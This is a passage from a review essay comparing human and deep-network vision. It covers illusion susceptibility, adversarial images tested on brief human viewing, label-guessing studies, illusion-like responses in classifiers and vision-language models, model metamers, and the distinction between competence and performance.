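Replacing the discs with soccer balls, changing the colours or rotating the figure made little difference to who was most susceptible, but switching to another illusion usually did. Cretenoud and colleagues concluded that the illusions they tested do not all share a single mechanism.

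These groups were small enough to produce some high correlations by chance. When the researchers simulated 20 people and completely unrelated illusions, about 20% of the correlations between illusions exceeded 0.3. In the third experiment, only 16% did, so there was no sign of a general relation. In the second, 27% did, compared with 15% in the corresponding simulation, so some weak relations may be real.

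Imprecise measurement also hides relations. The usual correction is

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of first measure × reliability of second)

Correcting for measurement reliability raises an observed correlation of 0.2 to 0.4 if each measure has a reliability of 0.5. After correction, 55% of the correlations between illusions exceeded 0.3 in the second experiment and 32% in the third. Correlations within an illusion were still much more consistent. *Individual differences in the perception of visual illusions are stable across eyes* (Cretenoud, Grzeczkowski and colleagues, 2021) also found that individual differences persisted over time and across two ways of measuring them, so unstable measurement is unlikely to explain the weak relations.

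The strongest contrary evidence comes from *A novel visual illusion paradigm provides evidence for a general factor* (Makowski, Te and colleagues, 2023). In this study, 250 people judged, for example, which of two lines was longer while an illusion pushed them towards the wrong answer. Across ten illusions, a statistical model with one general factor fitted the errors best, and that factor explained 48% of the variance. But some illusions were much more closely linked to the factor than others. The model's predicted correlation between two illusions is the product of their links with the general factor. For the Müller-Lyer illusion and the vertical-horizontal illusion (in which a vertical line looks longer than an equal horizontal one), this is 0.76 × 0.83 ≈ 0.63. For White's illusion, a contrast effect, and the Delboeuf illusion, in which a ring changes the apparent size of a disc inside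 it, it is only 0.35 × 0.19 ≈ 0.07. A general factor could also come from something other than vision, since people who rush would make more errors in all ten tasks. Makowski and colleagues acknowledge that how people trade speed against accuracy could bias the scores.

The details of the displays matter too. *Closely matched comparisons suggest that separable processes mediate contextual size illusions* reports a 2025 study that used figures of similar dimensions and had people choose between two options. The Ebbinghaus and Delboeuf illusions correlated strongly, and the Ponzo illusion correlated with both, but the Müller-Lyer illusion correlated with none of the three. This fits poorly with Gregory's theory that depth scaling explains both the Ponzo and Müller-Lyer illusions. In Makowski and colleagues' data, however, those two illusions fell into the same group.

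A weak correlation doesn't rule out a shared cause with a modest effect. In 2011, Samuel Schwarzkopf and colleagues reported that people with a larger primary visual cortex were less susceptible to the Ebbinghaus and Ponzo illusions, with correlations of −0.38 and −0.48. If the size of this area were the only thing the two illusions had in common, the expected correlation between them would be (−0.38) × (−0.48) ≈ 0.18. The observed correlation was 0.24, which is too small to be statistically significant in 30 people.

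However, Jastrzębowska, Ozkirli and colleagues (2026), in *Is there a neural common factor for visual illusions?*, did not find the same link with brain size. They tested 30 people on 13 illusions, and the correlation between the size of the primary visual cortex and the strength of a version of the Ponzo illusion was 0.005. Most of the illusions also correlated only weakly with each other, except for variants of the same figure and two illusions in which shapes disappear from a regular pattern. Thirty people are too few to rule out small effects.

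Even a perfect study of this kind would detect only causes that vary from person to person. Suppose everyone's visual system enlarges distant objects by the same amount, and this produces two illusions. People might still differ in how carefully they look at each figure, and their care with one figure could be unrelated to their care with the other. The correlation between the strengths of the two illusions would then be zero, even though they shared their main cause. The weak correlations are therefore good evidence against a common source of individual differences, but weaker evidence against a common mechanism.

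### People shown attacks designed for networks

Attacks often transfer between networks, and Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, asked whether they also transfer to people:

1. Take ten image classifiers and add a first layer to each that blurs the edges of the picture, as the eye does when someone looks at the centre.
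2. For each photograph, search for a perturbation that makes the networks mistake one category for another, such as a cat for a dog.
3. Show the result to a person for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by random black-and-white patterns that limit further processing.
4. Ask the person to choose between the two categories.

Thirty-eight people took part. In one condition, both of the available answers were wrong. For example, people might have to choose between "cat" and "dog" for a picture of an aeroplane that had been altered to make the networks classify it as a dog. People chose the attacker's target more than half the time in all three pairs of categories (cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, and broccoli and cabbage). Making the picture harder to see would not alone have favoured the target.

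When the correct answer was available, people made more mistakes on attacked pictures than on clean ones. As a control, the researchers also turned the perturbation upside down before adding it, which kept its contrast and texture but broke its match with the photograph. People made fewer mistakes on these pictures than on the attacked ones, though the difference was only borderline for spiders and snakes. The effect was similar but far stronger in two networks that the researchers had not used in the search. The attacks fooled these networks 57% to 89% of the time, while the upside-down perturbations changed their answers on fewer than 1.5% of the pictures.

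The perturbations were visible, changing pixels by up to 32 brightness steps out of 255, or up to 40 when neither answer was correct. Goodfellow and colleagues had needed about one step to fool GoogLeNet. People with unlimited time generally still recognized the object. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that the brain may use feedback connections to correct the error when it has more time, but also that people may have other weaknesses that attacks built on these networks don't exploit.

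"Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans" did not test what caused the human errors. It reports, from visual inspection, that the attacks broke up or sharpened edges, altered textures and used dark areas. If an attack gives a spider something like a snake's texture, a person and a network could both respond to that texture while processing it quite differently. The search for perturbations may favour such patterns, since a perturbation that fools ten networks probably relies less on the quirks of any one of them.

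Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, later reported that subtle perturbations also influence people. A measurable influence is different from a complete change of answer. A network may confidently call a slightly altered image of an elephant a clock, while a person would probably dismiss the alteration as a flaw in the image.

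Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, asked whether people can guess a network's answer. Most of their experiments used pictures that look like meaningless patterns but that a network confidently labels as objects. When 200 people chose between the network's label and a random one, they picked the network's label 74% of the time. With 48 labels to choose from, 88% of people did better than chance. The proportion was about the same when the question was simply "What is this?", with no mention of a machine.

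Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data and objected to the way of counting behind the 88%. With 48 pictures and 48 labels, a person who agreed with the network on only two pictures counted as doing better than chance, as did half of those who agreed on one. Someone choosing blindly would agree on at least two pictures 26% of the time and on exactly one 37% of the time. Blindfolded people would therefore score about 26% + 37%/2 ≈ 45% on this measure. None of the 335 people who chose among 48 labels agreed with the network on even half of the pictures. The average agreement in each kind of experiment gives a clearer picture:

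| What people did | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Chose between the network's label and a random one | 74.2% | 50% |
| Chose between the network's first and second choices | 61.6% | 50% |
| Chose among 48 labels | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Matched patterns like television static to labels | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Guessed which wrong digit the network had seen | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Judged photographs with noise in one corner | 73.5% | 50% |
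| Judged altered three-dimensional objects | 59.6% | 50% |

Agreement also varied greatly between pictures. With 48 labels, it was at or below chance for 21 of the 48 pictures, while a few others, such as the pattern labelled "chainlink fence", looked like the object their label named.

Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were using rough similarities to rule out unlikely labels. One pattern that a network labelled a volcano contained a bright orange curve. If the other options are random, "volcano" may be the only one that suggests something orange and glowing. They therefore offered "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" as the alternatives. Across ten pictures, people chose the network's label 28.5% of the time when the alternatives were competing options like these and 49.8% of the time when they were random. Chance was 25%. The network had been more than 99% confident with all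 1,000 of its labels available.

Zhou and Firestone had anticipated this objection by having people choose between the network's first and second choices. But Dujmović and colleagues point out that when a network is over 99% confident in its first choice, its second may not look like a serious alternative to people. They also found that people agreed with networks only at chance level on some other kinds of attack.

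The two papers are compatible if the claim is only that people can often see some connection between a pattern and a network's label, such as red lines that resemble the stitching on a baseball. These connections could help researchers describe what an attack exploits, but recognizing one after seeing the label is much easier than making the same mistake unprompted.

### Networks that respond to human illusions

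The opposite comparison tests whether figures that fool people also affect networks. In the scintillating grid, grey bars cross on a black background with a white disc at each crossing, and dark smudges seem to flicker inside the discs. In *ImageNet-trained deep neural networks exhibit illusion-like response to the Scintillating grid*, Sun and Dekel (2021) looked for a similar effect in two image classifiers, VGG-19 and ResNet-101.

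They darkened the discs step by step and measured how far the activations near the network's output moved from those for white discs:

R(μ) = Σ |aₖ(μ) − aₖ(1)|

μ is the brightness of the discs, from 1 for white to 0 for black, and aₖ is the activation of unit k. Normally, R should rise as the discs get darker. But if the network responds to white discs as though they were partly black, its response to black discs might be closer to its response to white ones than its response to grey discs is. For example, R might be 1.2 for grey and 1.0 for black, in which case the drop of 0.2 measures the illusion-like response.

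Averaged over 375 versions of the grid, R in VGG-19 rose until the brightness reached 0.45 and then fell. The drop was smaller when the researchers made the bars wavy or the discs larger, which also weakens the illusion for people. There was no average drop when they removed the bars, shifted them away from the discs or put the discs in ordinary photographs. ResNet-101 gave similar results.

These controls make a coincidence less likely, but they don't establish a shared mechanism. The bars had a brightness of 0.5, so grey discs nearly blend into them, and that alone might make the grey version unusual. Sun and Dekel varied the background and the discs' borders and found this explanation less consistent with the results. People need to move their eyes to see the flicker, while the networks received a single still image, so at least part of the human cause must be missing from the networks.

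The effect was almost absent in the networks' first layers and grew in the middle ones. Sun and Dekel think this fits an origin in the cortex better than one in the retina. But their argument works only if the layers of a network correspond to stages of the visual system, and a shared illusion alone can't show that they do.

Lonnqvist, Bornet and colleagues (2021), in *A comparative biology approach to DNN modeling of vision*, describe small networks that showed several classic illusions but not a brightness-gradient illusion, and more advanced networks that showed the gradient illusion but little or no effect on others. They argue that nobody knows which illusions a good model of human vision should reproduce. People vary greatly, and some aren't deceived by certain illusions at all, so a network's failure to reproduce one doesn't prove that its vision differs from every person's.

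A further problem is that vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words, may have learned from books and websites what people report about famous illusions. In *The Illusion-Illusion* (2024), Claude 3, GPT-4o and Gemini Pro reported illusions even in simple control pictures that were not designed to resemble any illusion. The best models also did worse when the question called the picture an illusion. *Illusions in Humans and AI* (Yang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one of two arcs really is longer, but GPT-4o and Qwen treated the difference as an illusion.

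In *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, Watanabe (2026) tried to separate how a model recognizes a figure from how it responds to the picture. The study used new drawings of 25 illusions, each with one version that reversed the parts causing the illusion and a control version that removed them. Two Claude models, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, gave 460,800 answers, with and without the option to reason first.

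For figures in which one side should look longer, larger or lighter, Watanabe calculated

D = answers naming the illusion's side / all answers naming either side

A model that always answered "top" would score 0.5, because the reversed drawings move the illusion to the other side. A score above 0.5 means that the answers depend on the picture.

When asked about the physical facts, Sonnet gave the illusion answer less than 1% of the time. It also detected nearly all real differences of 10% in the control drawings. But when Watanabe stated that two lines were equal and then asked which looked longer, the illusion answers returned. For Sonnet with reasoning, D was 0.85 on these questions, and 16 of the 25 illusions had an effect that depended on the picture. This is good evidence that the answers weren't always recited from memory.

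But for five figures, models also gave the illusion answer to the controls. In the Kanizsa triangle, for instance, people see a triangle that isn't there between discs with pieces cut out. The models still reported a triangle in 90–100% of cases when the cut-outs faced outwards and no longer suggested one. The "rotating snakes", a still pattern of coloured rings that seems to turn, showed both influences together. The models nearly always answered that a control pattern was rotating, although people don't see it move. Yet when Sonnet with reasoning named a direction for the real illusion, it was the predicted one 99% of the time.

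The models almost never reported the scintillating grid illusion when asked neutrally how the picture looked, even though VGG-19 and ResNet-101 had shown an illusion-like response to it. But they often reported the smudges in the Hermann grid. The models have no retinal ganglion cells to produce that answer. They might have another visual process with a similar result, or they might have learned how people describe such grids. Watanabe says the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

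### What a network treats as the same

Two systems can also make identical errors on every ordinary input and still differ inside. Suppose that each input has three parts, and that the second and third are always equal in ordinary inputs. System A computes x₁ + x₂, system B computes x₁ + x₃, and each answers "cat" if its total is above 2.5:

| Input | A's total | B's total | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
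| Ordinary cat, (2, 1, 1) | 3 | 3 | Both "cat" |
| Ordinary faint cat, (1, 1, 1) | 2 | 2 | Both wrong |
| Built to match the first cat in A, (0, 3, 0) | 3 | 0 | Only A says "cat" |

The shared error on the faint cat is no evidence that A and B use the same information. The last input distinguishes them because it changes the information B uses but preserves everything A keeps about the first cat.

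In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) applied this idea to networks that recognize images or sounds. They chose a natural input and a layer, then searched for a very different input that produced nearly the same activations at that layer. The result is a metamer for the network, like the differently composed lights that look identical to a person. If people discarded the same information as the network, they should recognize the metamer as the same kind of thing as the original.

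People could sometimes recognize metamers from the early layers, but many from the late layers looked or sounded like noise to them. The network had kept enough information to classify the object but discarded information that people need to recognize it. Changes in training, including adversarial training, made the metamers more recognizable but didn't eliminate the difference between networks and people.

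Other networks often failed to recognize the metamers too, and they tended to fail on the same ones that people did. Any object recognizer has to ignore some information, such as where in the picture a cat is sitting. If the networks ignored only what the task requires them to ignore, they should recognize one another's metamers. Their failures suggest that each network also discards information in its own way, even when their accuracy is similar.

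Metamers partly avoid the objection that optimized inputs put a network into an abnormal state. Feature visualization usually drives units far beyond their normal range, whereas a good metamer recreates the activations of a natural input at the chosen layer. If the match is exact, later layers that receive only those activations must respond as they did to the natural input. Earlier layers may still behave abnormally, so a metamer shows what information is missing at a given layer, but not how the network normally removes it.

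### Performance and competence

The psychologist Chaz Firestone, who worked on the label-guessing experiments, draws on a distinction from linguistics and psychology between *competence*, what a system knows or can do, and *performance*, what it does under particular conditions. Someone who mishears a sentence in a noisy room may still know the language well. Similarly, a person and a network might have similar knowledge of what objects look like but make different errors because the person has blurry peripheral vision and the network has only 1,000 possible answers.

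According to Lonnqvist and colleagues, Firestone proposes three ways to make comparisons fairer: put human limits on machines, put machine limits on people, and fit the task to each. Elsayed and colleagues did the first by blurring the networks' input and the second by showing people pictures only briefly. Zhou and Firestone also limited people by making them pick from a list of labels, because a network can't answer "that's just a pattern".

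These adjustments can reveal similarities that an ordinary test would hide, but they can also create them. Showing someone a picture for 63 milliseconds removes much of the processing that makes human vision reliable, so the resulting errors may reveal little about how people see when they have time. And if researchers attribute every remaining difference to performance limits, no result could count against shared competence. They need to derive a separate, testable prediction from each limit they propose. For example, if blurry peripheral vision explains why people resist an attack, people should become more vulnerable when the perturbation is large enough to see, and networks should become less vulnerable when their input is blurred.

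In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner questions whether human judgement should be the standard at all. If a network uses a pattern that really predicts the label, its unusual answer may reflect something true about the data that people can't perceive. The network's competence would then differ from ours, and its disagreement with people would not by itself show that it was less capable.

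Buckner doesn't conclude that every such pattern is worth trusting, since some may be artefacts of how a system records or processes the world. A viewer might mistake a lens flare for a strange light in the sky, for example, but one who understands cameras can use it to work out where the sun was. Buckner argues that researchers need a similar understanding of the artefacts of deep networks before they can decide which unfamiliar patterns to study, use or remove.

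The relabelling experiments of Ilyas and colleagues support the first part of this argument, because they revealed useful patterns that people can't see. Nakkiran's attacks limit how far that part applies. A new network trained on the images from those attacks learned nothing useful, so there is no reason to think the errors reflected a real pattern that people had missed.
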